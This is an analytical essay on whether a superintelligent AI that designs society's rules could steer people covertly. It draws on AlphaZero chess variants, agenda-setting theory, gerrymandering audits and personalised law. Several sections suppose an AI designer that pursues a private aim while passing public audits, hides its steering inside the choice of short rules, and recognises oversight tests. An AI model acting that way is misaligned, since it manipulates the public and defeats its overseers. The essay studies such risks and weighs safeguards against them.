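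AlphaZero's games are also an uncertain guide to human ones. At the first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89 per cent of games had a winner, compared with 16 per cent of AlphaZero's games at one second a move. The players in Chennai had little time and presumably made many more mistakes. They might have drawn few quick games with castling as well, so the figure doesn't show what the new rule did. But the gap does show how wrong a designer could be about people if it tested a rule only on players as strong as AlphaZero. The AI Economist's planner similarly tested its taxes only on workers who never misread them.

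The Chennai players understood the no-castling rule but still played from habits formed in ordinary chess. In one game, White developed a knight on the fourth move to the square where it nearly always goes in ordinary chess. AlphaZero preferred to keep that square free for a pawn, which would help shelter a king that could no longer castle. Kramnik thought that even with computers, people would need decades to understand no-castling openings as deeply as they understand ordinary ones. By contrast, he found that the stalemate rule hardly affected openings. The length of a rule therefore doesn't show how much of people's old knowledge it will make useless.

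### Forecasts are easier to share than skill

AlphaZero found these effects by playing, not by deducing them from the rules, and the researchers published the results. Anyone can now read that Torpedo favours White without understanding any of its games. Similarly, a council with a good traffic model could print its forecast for the market next to the parking charge. That would do much to meet the third test, that people can foresee what a rule does to society.

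People would still have to decide whether to believe the forecast. A forecast about chess is easy to check, since anyone with enough computing power can train another program on the same rules and compare the results. A forecast about a town depends on how well the designer has modelled its people, and outsiders would have trouble checking that model if only a superintelligence could build it.

People also need more than a forecast to know what to do. A player who has read that Torpedo favours White still doesn't know how to defend as Black. For that, she would need some of AlphaZero's understanding of the game.

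### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to pass on some of that understanding, using ordinary chess. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps solve a task. They represented each concept as a pattern of activity inside AlphaZero's network. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero rated best in a position with worse lines from its search, and looked for the simplest pattern that distinguished them at every step. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves.

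This produced far more concepts than anyone could teach, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They counted a concept as new to this student if it chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. They trained the student on examples of the concept, tested it on new ones, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones, which left fewer than two in every hundred of the original concepts.

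Some of the patterns that failed applied to only one position, and others were already familiar to chess players, so failing didn't necessarily mean that a pattern was beyond human understanding.

Four grandmasters took part, including three rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

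| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could vary. No comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the concepts and how much from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

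One of the successes was the concept of improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further, so that the opponent would push a pawn to chase it away, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever. They found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

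One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved giving up material for space. They found AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles, but not all the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, they considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent could try to keep an extra piece or pawn.

Chess players already have the vocabulary to describe both ideas. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from human players in its priorities. People learn to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety, and they apply those principles to new positions. AlphaZero never learned them as principles and departs from them whenever its calculations favour something else.

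This gives hope that people could learn to foresee what a superintelligence's rules would do. But these learners had spent much of their lives on chess, and the researchers had chosen concepts that were likely to be teachable. Most people living under a rule would have to rely on a few experts who had learned to foresee its effects, as they rely on accountants now.

### Conitzer's ants

Even experts might be unable to follow a sufficiently capable designer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could not have imagined, and that human concepts would fit these options awkwardly at best. He can't give a direct example, since any option he thought of would be one that a human had thought of. Instead, he imagines humans serving ants and writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view.

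In one memoir, the humans may do only things that ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the colony. When a fungus spreads, they aren't allowed to develop a treatment because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies to spear them. The ants would have objected if they had understood, but they have no concept of a farm. In a third, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they knew physics, and decides to put some of them on very fast spaceships. This resembles the method Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand physics would be a different creature.

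Conitzer writes about how to instruct an AI, but his argument also applies to legible rules. The humans who may do only what ants recognise are in effect required to keep their help simple, and colonies are lost as a result. The humans with the farms show the danger of lifting that requirement.

He considers the possibility that AI will not get so far ahead. If a talented person could almost reach its level on any one topic after a lifetime of study, people could still usefully take part in decisions. He finds it hard to be confident of this. Humans appeared only recently, so it would be a coincidence if they were already near the limit of intelligence. And after a century of quantum physics, people still lack a good intuitive grasp of it.

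The grandmaster results count slightly against Conitzer. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, yet strong players apparently picked up some of its ideas from a few examples. But chess is a favourable case, because even a beginner could list every move available to AlphaZero. Conitzer is worried about options that would not be on anyone's list, and chess experiments cannot show how many of those there are.

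His example from physics is less discouraging than it looks, because physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments very accurately even though they find the theory strange. Drivers can likewise plan around brakes they don't understand. If a superintelligence told a town that a new rule would close half its shops, the residents could object without following the reasoning. But just as nobody could tell the ants what the spaceships were for, some effects might be impossible to describe in human terms.

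### Planning without knowing how it ends

Agency requires only partial foresight, and chess players do well with very little. Nobody knows for certain whether the starting position is a draw. Players look a few moves ahead and then rely on rough guides, such as counting a rook as about five pawns.

A strong player's judgment can be better than a machine's. In the 1990s, chess programs rated the Berlin Defence as leaving White about a pawn ahead. Vladimir Kramnik thought Black's position was better than that, and he used the defence successfully in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. Modern programs rate most of the resulting positions as equal.

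But Kramnik was playing against another human, who could see about as far ahead as he could. Chess ratings show how much this matters. Under the standard Elo formula, a player can expect half the points against an equal, about 9 per cent against someone rated 400 points higher, and about 1 per cent against someone rated 800 points higher. She knows the rules equally well in each case, and her rough guides are just as good. Against the strongest opponent she can still choose her moves, but they make almost no difference to the result.

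A superintelligence that set the rules and then left people alone would not be an opponent in this sense. People would mostly be dealing with one another, and partial foresight might serve them about as well as it does now. It would help them much less if they also had to compete with AI systems that saw much further ahead. A weak player would be worse off still if her opponent had picked the variant, knowing which side it favoured.

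## Agendas and electoral maps: steering people through rules they understand

A player who picks the chess variant has an advantage that her opponent can't remove by studying the rules. A committee chair often has the same advantage, even under rules that take a minute to learn.

Suppose three people must choose one of three options by majority vote. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. They vote on two of the options and then put the winner against the third. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if she starts with A against C, it is B. Whichever option enters last wins, so the chair can decide the result by setting the order.

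The voters could try to outwit the chair by looking ahead. With C last, the first voter can see that A would eventually lose to C, so he might vote for B, his second choice, which would beat C. If all three voters look ahead like this, B wins. But the chair can plan for this too. She gets B by putting C last, C by putting A last, and A by putting B last. She only needs to know whether the voters will look ahead.

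### McKelvey's theorem

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that three options normally can beat one another in a circle when options differ in more than one respect, as budgets do if they vary in both their total and the share for schools. Almost any two options are then linked by a chain of proposals, each of which beats the one before it by majority vote. A chair could therefore lead voters from almost any option to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less.

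The theorem assumes only that small changes to an option make small differences to how much voters like it, and that no two voters have identical preferences over any region of the space. The main exception is when some option can't lose to any other, which requires an almost perfectly balanced set of voters.

To use the theorem, a chair must also know every voter's preferences, and people must vote honestly at each step, even when they barely prefer the new proposal, as Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. She must also be free to choose the number and order of proposals. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy into the last vote, so she can replace it only with something a majority prefers. If she has to announce the whole agenda in advance, voters who look ahead can also limit her. However,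 *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this second limit assumes a special type of agenda, and that the wider range of agendas allowed by common parliamentary practice gives the chair more influence, even over strategic voters.

There is also a limit to how far a chair can move policy with each vote. Feld and colleagues measure this limit using the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side of it. The yolk is small when opinions are spread almost evenly around a centre. Each successful proposal can lie at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the one it replaces, so a chair who wants to move policy outwards by a hundred radii needs at least fifty votes, more than she could hold in practice.

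A superintelligence could know people's preferences far better than any human chair does, but it could not shorten the chain of votes, because the minimum length depends on the voters.

### Voters who foresee everything

Looking ahead protects voters less if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies. The chair likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. The existing policy is Z, there will be three votes, and the voters rank the policies like this:

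| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The chair proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes by two votes to one. The committee ends up with W, although all three voters prefer Z, the policy they started with.

This is easy to understand if the voters think only about the vote in front of them. But each proposal would still pass if they foresaw how the later votes would go, though not always with the same two voters in favour. If they reject Y in the first vote, the chair will use her two remaining votes to move from Z to Y and then to X. If they accept Y, she will use those two votes to reach W. The first vote is therefore a choice between X and W, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W.

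These voters pass all four tests. They know the rule, can predict what their own votes will lead to, foresee the group's outcome, and know that the others see it too. Nothing is hidden, so nobody has steered them covertly, yet they end up with an outcome that each of them likes less. Legible rules protect people from surprises, but a designer who controls which choices they get can still steer them.

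Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds of voting, the chair always gets her favourite policy if for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. They show that this condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more respects, and always holds when she can add payments to particular groups. When the question concerns a single issue, the chair can often create the condition by bundling in other issues, including ones that everyone had regarded as settled.

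The voters in the example could protect themselves with a binding agreement to reject every proposal. Removing the deadline may also help. Ali and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that endless chances to reconsider severely limit the chair's power.

### The flying club

Michael Levine, a law professor, belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to buy. He was responsible for the agenda and turned to Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology who studied committees. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about which of these to choose and were going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott described what followed in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) and *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

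Nobody can compare several hundred fleets two at a time in an evening, so an agenda breaks the decision into questions, and each answer removes many fleets at once. The choice of questions can affect the outcome. Suppose there are only three possible fleets, and 40 per cent of members want only four-seat planes, 35 per cent want only six-seaters, and 25 per cent want a mixture. Members who want a single type rank the mixture second, and those who want the mixture rank four-seaters second. The mixture would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote.

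If the first vote is on whether all the planes should be of one type, and members vote according to their favourite fleet, 75 per cent vote yes, and the four-seaters then beat the six-seaters. If the first vote is on whether the club should buy any six-seaters, 60 per cent vote yes, and the mixture wins the next vote. Both agendas look sensible, and a member who had seen only one would have little reason to suspect that another could have produced a different fleet.

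The club's members worked through Levine and Plott's questions and ended up with the kind of fleet the agenda was designed to produce. Accounts differ on what they noticed. A book review in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, repeated the economist Charles Holt's story that the club's president wanted different planes and kept trying to depart from the agenda, but was ruled out of order each time. Holt also wrote that the club asked both men to resign after they published their strategy. Plott denied this in a note printed with the review. He said the club generally liked the agenda and congratulated Levine on it, and that he himself had never been a member, although the 1978 article describes both men as members.

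Holt and Plott also disagree about when the survey of members' preferences took place. Holt wrote that Levine and Plott used it to design the agenda, while Plott said that they sent it out afterwards, which let them test whether the agenda had made a difference. If Plott is right, a good guess about what members wanted was enough to steer them.

In Plott's account, Levine first asked him how to find the best decision. Plott replied that no decision was best or fair, and that the outcome would depend on the agenda. He then suggested procedures that would be fair and also lead to the decision Levine liked best. The theory partly supports Plott, because when options beat one another in a circle, the order of voting decides the result, and no order is neutral.

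One meeting can't show what the club would have done under a different agenda, so Levine and Plott also ran laboratory experiments. Caltech's history of experimental economics reports that an agenda could influence a committee's decision in a range of circumstances. A later chapter, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), says this is clearly true when the experimenters severely restrict conversation among members. This fits the example from Ali and colleagues, whose voters needed to make an agreement. In other experiments, Morris Fiorina and Plott set up committees in which no option could beat all the others. Theory predicted chaos, but Caltech reports that the committees' decisions were very regular. The evidence for agenda control is therefore weaker for people who can talk freely than for people who each answer a designer's questions alone.

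### Lines on a map

Electoral maps can steer people who vote only once, unlike agendas, which steer people through several votes on the same question. The rule is simple. Each person votes in the district where she lives, and the candidate with the most votes wins that district's seat. The district lines are public, and anyone can look up her own district.

Suppose nine towns of equal size have to form three districts of three. Four towns favour the Blue party and five favour Orange.

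| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Blue | Blue | Orange |
| Centre | Blue | Orange | Blue |
| South | Orange | Orange | Orange |

Blue has a minority of the towns but wins two of the three seats if each row is a district, and one if each column is. "Districts run east to west" is as short and clear as "districts run north to south", and both rules produce tidy shapes. A voter who knows only how her own town votes can't tell which rule favours her party.

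There are ten ways to divide these towns into three connected districts. Three of them give Blue two seats, and the other seven give it one. If the mapmaker chose the rows, anyone could compare that map with the other nine and see that it was better for Blue than most. But a map picked at random would do as well for Blue three times in ten, so the comparison is weak evidence that the mapmaker wanted to help the party. A designer can therefore influence the result quite a lot without its choice looking unusual.

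### Comparing a map with its alternatives

A real state has far too many possible maps to list, so researchers use computers to draw a sample that follows the stated criteria, such as equal populations, connected and compact districts, and few split counties. They use votes from past elections to estimate how many seats each party would win under each map. If the proposed map gives one party many more seats than almost all the sampled maps do, the stated criteria can't easily explain the difference.

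The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania relied on such a comparison in 2018, in *League of Women Voters v. Commonwealth*. A Republican-controlled legislature had drawn the state's congressional map in 2011. Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats in each of the next three elections, including 2012, when Democratic candidates received slightly more votes. Jowei Chen, a political scientist, had a computer draw 500 maps that followed the usual criteria, and none of them gave Republicans 13 seats. Neither did any of another 500 that also protected sitting members of Congress. The legislature's map also split 28 counties, while the maps in Chen's first set split between 11 and 16.

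The court treated Chen's evidence as perhaps the most compelling in the case. It ruled that the map violated the state constitution's guarantee of free and equal elections and later imposed a new one. Each party won nine seats in that autumn's election.

Nobody can list every map, so a critic might say that the computer had missed the maps most like the one in question. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2017), in *Assessing Significance in a Markov Chain without Mixing*, answer this objection with a program that starts from the disputed map and makes a long series of small random changes, keeping only those that obey the criteria. They proved that a map picked at random from those that meet the criteria has a probability of at most √(2ε) of being among the most biased fraction ε of the maps in its own series. If only one in two million maps in the series is as biased as the original, the probability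 is at most one in a thousand. The proof holds even if the program hasn't explored all the possibilities.

The United States Supreme Court was less receptive, holding in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts can't decide whether a map is too partisan. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that Chen had drawn 3,000 maps of North Carolina and that every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the state's own map. The majority replied that a comparison doesn't settle how much bias is too much, and that a baseline built from each state's own criteria would vary from state to state. The second point exposes a gap in the method, because a designer who can choose the criteria can use them to steer the result. For example, the designer could insist on compact districts in a state where one party's voters are packed into the cities. The comparison wouldn't reveal this bias because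 every map in it would share it.

### Testing other rules in the same way

The same method could in principle expose other steered rules. Suppose the council picks one of the 2,700 possible parking signs that charge one price for one block of hours, and says it wants to reduce the time drivers spend circling. An auditor could estimate how many minutes each sign would save and how much trade the market would lose. If two hundred signs saved about as many minutes as the council's choice, and that choice was the worst of them for the market, the council would need to explain why it chose that sign.

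The auditor has to compare the sign with others that serve the stated aim about equally well. Any competent designer will pick a rule that is unusually good at something, so being unusual is not in itself suspicious. The auditor also has to check the right effects. If she compares only market trade, she will miss that the council chose the sign to lower house prices near the station. And if she checks 200 unrelated effects, she should expect the sign to rank among the most extreme 1 per cent on about two of them by chance.

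But the test works only if someone other than the designer can predict outcomes. Electoral maps are unusually easy to test because old ballots can be recounted under new district lines, though researchers have to assume that people would have voted the same way in a different district. Nobody has comparable records for a new tax or a new form of property. In the flower game, Koster and colleagues could forecast results for human groups because they had hundreds of earlier games to learn from, but a rule that changed what people wanted or how they lived would have few useful precedents. If only a superintelligence could forecast competently, the auditor would have to rely on its forecasts to check its work.

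### How much steering short rules allow

Keeping rules short limits steering by leaving the designer fewer rules to choose from, but the limit is loose. Suppose the designer can choose freely among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally short rules, one for each way of answering twenty yes-or-no questions. If it can predict the result of each rule, it can pick the one with the outcome it most prefers from about a million options.

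How good that outcome is depends on how much the outcomes differ. If the designer's scores for them follow a bell curve and are unrelated to one another, the best of the million will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average. A man that far above average in height would be about 2.1 metres tall.

The designer could also use its choice of rule to settle many small things at once. Suppose a town has twenty shops, and each rule leads to a different, effectively random pattern of which shops survive. The chance that at least one of the million rules produces exactly the pattern the designer wants is about 63 per cent. If the designer cares about only eighteen of the shops, the chance is about 98 per cent. People could know the chosen rule by heart and never suspect that the designer had used it to decide which shops would close.

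Such a designer could pursue a private aim without choosing a rule that was bad for people. Suppose it considers only the 1 per cent of rules that are best for them, which leaves about 10,500. If its private aim is unrelated to the public one, the rule it likes best among these would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average on its private measure. An observer who checked only whether the rule served the public well would be satisfied.

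Simplicity still removes most of the council's room to steer, measured in yes-or-no choices. Picking one of the 2,700 parking signs takes about eleven such choices, while picking one of the 10²⁴ possible daily schedules takes about eighty. But the room to steer adds up over time. A designer that picks one of only sixteen rules each year has 16⁵ = 2²⁰ possible sequences after five years, as many as there were rules in the example.

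These figures are upper limits. Many of the million rules might lead to nearly the same result, or there might be no short rule that produces the outcome the designer wants. The designer's forecasts will also be imperfect. If their correlation with actual outcomes is 0.5 rather than a perfect 1, the expected gain falls by half, from 4.9 standard deviations to about 2.4.

### When choosing a rule is covert steering

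Every good designer chooses rules for their effects. A council that wants clear streets, for example, should pick a charge that clears them. Steering people covertly requires three things: the designer chooses a rule to produce an outcome, the people under the rule don't foresee that outcome, and nobody has told them about it. Each of these three conditions raises difficulties that writers on manipulation by AI systems have also faced.

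In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues organise the existing definitions of manipulation around four questions: whether the system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, whether it does so intentionally, whether it does so covertly, and whether the result is harmful. Under their own definition, which leaves out harm, a system manipulates someone if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change that person intentionally and covertly. The words "as though" matter because nobody can rely on a neural network's answers about its motives.

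We can apply this idea to rules by asking whether the designer would have chosen differently if the rule no longer led to the outcome in question. Suppose a parking charge will close the market. A council that wants the land would drop the charge if it learned that the market would survive, while a council that wants only clear streets would keep it. The first council is steering the town towards closure, and doing so covertly if it keeps quiet. The second isn't, but by keeping quiet it still denies people the information they need to oppose the charge. The puzzle about the AI that topped up Ann's earnings also depended on what the AI would have done in other circumstances.

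One could try this directly with an AI designer by giving it a false forecast for the market and watching whether it changed the charge. Koster and colleagues did something similar when they gave their manager false figures for the size of the field. But a superintelligence might well recognise the trick and set the charge with that in mind.

Other definitions fit rules less well. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if those techniques appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A biased electoral map need not impair anyone's decision, because each voter can still know the candidates and vote for the one she prefers. The map changes only how votes translate into seats. Definitions that require damage to an individual's reasoning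 therefore exclude much of what a rule-writer can do.

It is also unclear what counts as telling people. If the council mentions the market on page 900 of an annex, it has published the forecast without informing many traders. A sensible standard is whether people who care about an outcome would find out in time to object. By that standard, the flying club's agenda was covert steering unless Levine told the members what it was for. It may have done them little harm if Plott was right that they had no best fleet. But the order of the questions mattered more than any of their answers, and they lost the chance to argue about it.

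### Publishing forecasts for rejected rules

One remedy is to require the designer to publish the effects it expects from the rule it chose and from those it rejected. The town could then see that a slightly different charge would clear the streets nearly as well while keeping the market open. This would expose steering that leaves the public almost no worse off and is otherwise hard to notice.

Nobody could read a million forecasts, so someone would have to pick a few for comparison. If the designer picked them, it could select alternatives that made its own choice look good. It would be better to let outsiders name the alternatives and to require a forecast for each before the designer announces its decision.

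Forecasts for rejected rules are also usually impossible to check. The town will find out what happens under the charge it adopts, but not under the others. A designer could therefore build a reputation for accuracy with its forecasts for adopted rules while lying about the rejected ones. Trying different rules in different towns would help, at least for rules that can vary locally.

### Letting people choose among rules

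A designer that had to let people vote on its proposals would still have power over the outcome, because it would set the agenda. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. Suppose the median voter would like to spend £10 million on schools, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejection means a budget of £6 million, she will accept anything up to £14 million. If it means £2 million, she will accept up to £18 million. An official who wants a large budget can therefore get more when the fallback is worse for the voter.

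A longer menu doesn't solve the problem if the designer writes it. Suppose the designer offers people the sixteen rules it likes best out of 2²⁰ and lets them vote freely. Whatever they choose will be in the top 1/65,536 of the designer's ranking. People would have a real choice, and it might matter a great deal to them, but the designer would give up very little.

This remedy works better when people can add their own options to the menu, talk to one another before voting, and come back to the question later. They would still struggle to think of good alternatives if the designer were much better at finding them, but they could ask a rival AI system that did not share the designer's aims to propose some.

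### Choosing at random

A lottery would take the final choice away from the designer. Officials could draw up and publish a list of acceptable rules, then pick one in a public draw. For three voters whose preferences form a circle, drawing the order of votes at random would give each option an equal chance, which is about as fair as a procedure can be for them.

Jessica Taylor (2016) analysed a version of this for AI systems in *Quantilizers*. She proposed a system that ranks the possible actions and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1 per cent. With that fraction, the expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of, is at most a hundred times what it would be if the system picked at random from all the actions. Suppose one rule in 2²⁰ does exactly what a hostile designer secretly wants. A designer who is free to choose will pick that rule. If the rule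 is instead drawn at random from the 1 per cent that rank best for the public, the chance of getting the designer's rule is at most about one in 10,000.

This protection usually leaves the public with a worse rule than the best one available. On the earlier assumptions, the best rule for the public would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, while a random rule from the top 1 per cent would be about 2.7 above. A smaller list would reduce this loss but would also protect people less. The protection also depends on who decides which rules are acceptable. If the designer draws up the list, it can include only rules that produce the outcome it wants, and even an honest lottery would then only hide its control.

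### Limiting what the designer can predict

Hayek thought that lawgivers could be impartial because they did not know whom a law would help. Rules for a superintelligent designer could try to restore some of that ignorance. Iowa does this for electoral maps by forbidding the staff who draw them to use past election results, voters' party affiliations or the addresses of sitting politicians. A superintelligence could similarly receive only coarse data, so that it could forecast how a tax would affect people with low incomes in general but not how it would affect a particular town or family.

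A designer can often infer what it isn't supposed to know. Population density is a good guide to how Americans vote, so a map-drawer with only census data can guess much of the election results. A superintelligence would be far better at such inferences, and any data sufficient for it to write a good pension rule might also let it predict which families would benefit.

Withholding data would weaken useful forecasts as well as dangerous ones. If coarser data reduced the correlation between forecast and result from 0.5 to 0.1, the gain from picking the best of a million rules would fall from about 2.4 standard deviations to 0.5, whether the rule was picked for the public or for a private aim. Iowa's map-drawers, who work without election results, can't aim to give one party an advantage or check whether they have done so by accident. The legislators have those results, but they can see any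 bias only when the map reaches them.

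## Personal legal commands instead of general rules

Iowa keeps election results from the people who draw its electoral maps so that they can't draw them to help one party. Some legal scholars would have lawmakers do the opposite and use as much relevant information about each person as they can get. Each person would then receive an instruction that fits her situation, instead of having to work out how a general law applies to her. Such instructions would be easy to obey, and a superintelligence could presumably write excellent ones, but it is less clear that people could plan their lives around them.

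### Rules, standards and micro-directives

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, sets only a general requirement, and a judge decides afterwards whether a driver met it. The rule is clear but crude, since 55 is too fast in thick fog and may be needlessly slow on an empty road at noon. The standard can suit every case, but drivers have to guess how a judge would rule, and judges are inconsistent and already know whether there was a crash.

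Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". When someone faced a legal choice, a machine would send her the command that applied to her in that situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. A driver might see a speed limit of 48 on her dashboard, then 44 when it starts to rain.

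Early versions of personal legal commands exist. Casey and Niblett, in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, compare a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a clumsy rule, and treat traffic lights that respond to traffic as a step towards micro-directives. Engineers have also begun working on personal speed limits. *Recommendation of Adaptive Safe Speed Limits for Different Driver Profiles* (2025) proposes using deep learning to fit the recommended limit to the driver's skill.

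Lawmakers would have to state their goal precisely. As Casey and Niblett point out, a program told only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit at zero. Lawmakers would need to say how much extra travel time they would accept to prevent an accident, and how much weight to give pollution and fuel use. They never have to say this when they put 55 on a sign. If they published the weights, people would know more about the law's purpose than they do now. Klass, in *Tailoring ex Machina*, doubts that lawmakers could be this precise, because people usually work out and revise their goals while considering how to achieve them.

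The catalogue would be enormous even though each entry was simple. Suppose the speed limit on one stretch of road depends on six kinds of weather, ten levels of traffic, the hour of the day, twenty grades of driving record and five grades of vehicle condition. That makes 144,000 entries, each a single number. The machine chooses which entry applies and the driver sees one at a time, unlike a customer who can look through a long price list and choose from it.

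### Personalized Law

Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat make a broader case in their book *Personalized Law*. *What Is Personalized Law?* (Ben-Shahar 2022) gives examples. Dangerous drivers would have to drive more slowly or pay higher fines. Consumers who are poorer or more prone to mistakes would get longer to withdraw from a contract. The minimum age for driving or buying alcohol would depend on the risk each person posed. But Ben-Shahar thinks the approach is poorly suited to constitutional rights, and he would not let an algorithm rate people as more dangerous because of past discrimination against them.

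He responds to the charge of unfairness by arguing that treating people alike is unjust when it ignores relevant differences between them. He adds that an algorithm that weighs many facts about a person treats her as "a pool of one" rather than simply as a member of her age group or sex.

This reasonably answers the complaint that people would be treated differently, but it makes unfair treatment harder to spot. Kola Oba, the London driver, suspected Uber because it had offered a colleague £4 more for the same job. If the law gave everyone a different command by design, such a difference would not show that anyone had been treated unfairly. Ben-Shahar himself lists the worry that governments might use personal commands to "stealthily advance perverse policies". They would have a lot of room to do so. If each of the 144,000 entries can be any of ten speeds, choosing a catalogue takes about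 480,000 yes-or-no choices, compared with about eleven for one of the council's parking signs.

The predictability case for personalised law is stronger than it first appears. In an essay on the book, Mayson observes that personalised law would specify more in advance about what each individual must do. A driver whose licence gave her a personal limit of 50 for the year could plan around that number as easily as around a sign. But she would know less about the rules for everyone else, like the residents whose council wrote to each household with its own parking rate. A pedestrian judging whether to cross couldn't assume that the approaching car was subject to the usual limit. Mayson also raises the possibility that people would lose the shared experience of keeping the same rules.

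So personal commands don't necessarily stop people from planning their own affairs. Commands that change with circumstances are the bigger problem, and they would cause trouble even if everyone received the same ones.

### Next month's commute

Suppose a nurse has until Friday to accept a job 30 miles from home, starting next month. Under a fixed limit of 60 miles an hour, the drive would take at least 30 minutes. Under micro-directives, she might be allowed to drive 75 on a dry, quiet morning, which would get her there in 24 minutes, but only 40 on a wet, busy one, which would take 45. Her dashboard would show the exact limit each morning, but nobody can tell her by Friday what those limits will be, because they depend on next month's weather and traffic, and on her driving record, which might change if she brakes too hard next week.

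| Law | What she knows as she drives | What she knows a month ahead | What she knows about other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | Her limit is 60 | Her limit will be 60 | Their limit is 60 |
| Drive reasonably | Her own guess | Her guess for each kind of weather | They are making similar guesses |
| A personal limit, fixed for a year | Her exact limit | The same limit | Very little |
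| Micro-directives | Her exact limit | It will be between 40 and 75 | Very little |

The comparison makes the fixed limit look slightly better than it is, since rain and traffic would slow her down under any law. If the commands only required her to drive as a careful person would anyway, they would add almost nothing to her uncertainty, but there would be little reason to issue them. They are most useful when they differ from her own judgment, which is also when she is least able to predict them.

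The nurse needs only the command for her current situation to obey the law, but to plan she needs to know what the commands would be in situations she might choose, such as taking the job, asking for a later shift or moving closer to the hospital. The catalogue may contain those answers, but the machine sends her only the command for the present.

Casey and Niblett imagine private contracts that work in the same way. The parties would agree on broad objectives, and software would set the specific terms when the contract was due to be performed, using information gathered after signing. They compare this to riding in a self-driving car, which picks the lane and speed for its passenger. The comparison works for someone who cares only about reaching the destination, but a bakery taking orders in March for August weddings would also need to know what it would pay for flour.

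### The death of law

In *The Death of Law?*, the legal scholars Endicott and Yeung (2021) oppose the widespread use of micro-directives. They argue that the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves in certain crucial matters, and that public bodies must act for reasons they can explain and answer for. Their objection is not that the commands would be unpredictable, since they accept that people who received them on their phones, through what they call a "legal satnav", would know their legal position more clearly than ever before.

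The first principle is easiest to see in the law of wills. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed that when someone dies without a will, software should infer from her data whom she would have wanted to inherit. Endicott and Yeung ask why software that good shouldn't also replace the wills people do write, which may be out of date or badly expressed. By the same reasoning, it could manage people's property while they were alive, and even register two people as married because it predicted they would be happy. If the software sends a woman's uncle a present, she has done nothing he could thank her for. Endicott and Yeung conclude that the law should give effect to what people do, not to what they would prefer. They don't object to software that drafts a will for someone to sign, change or ignore.

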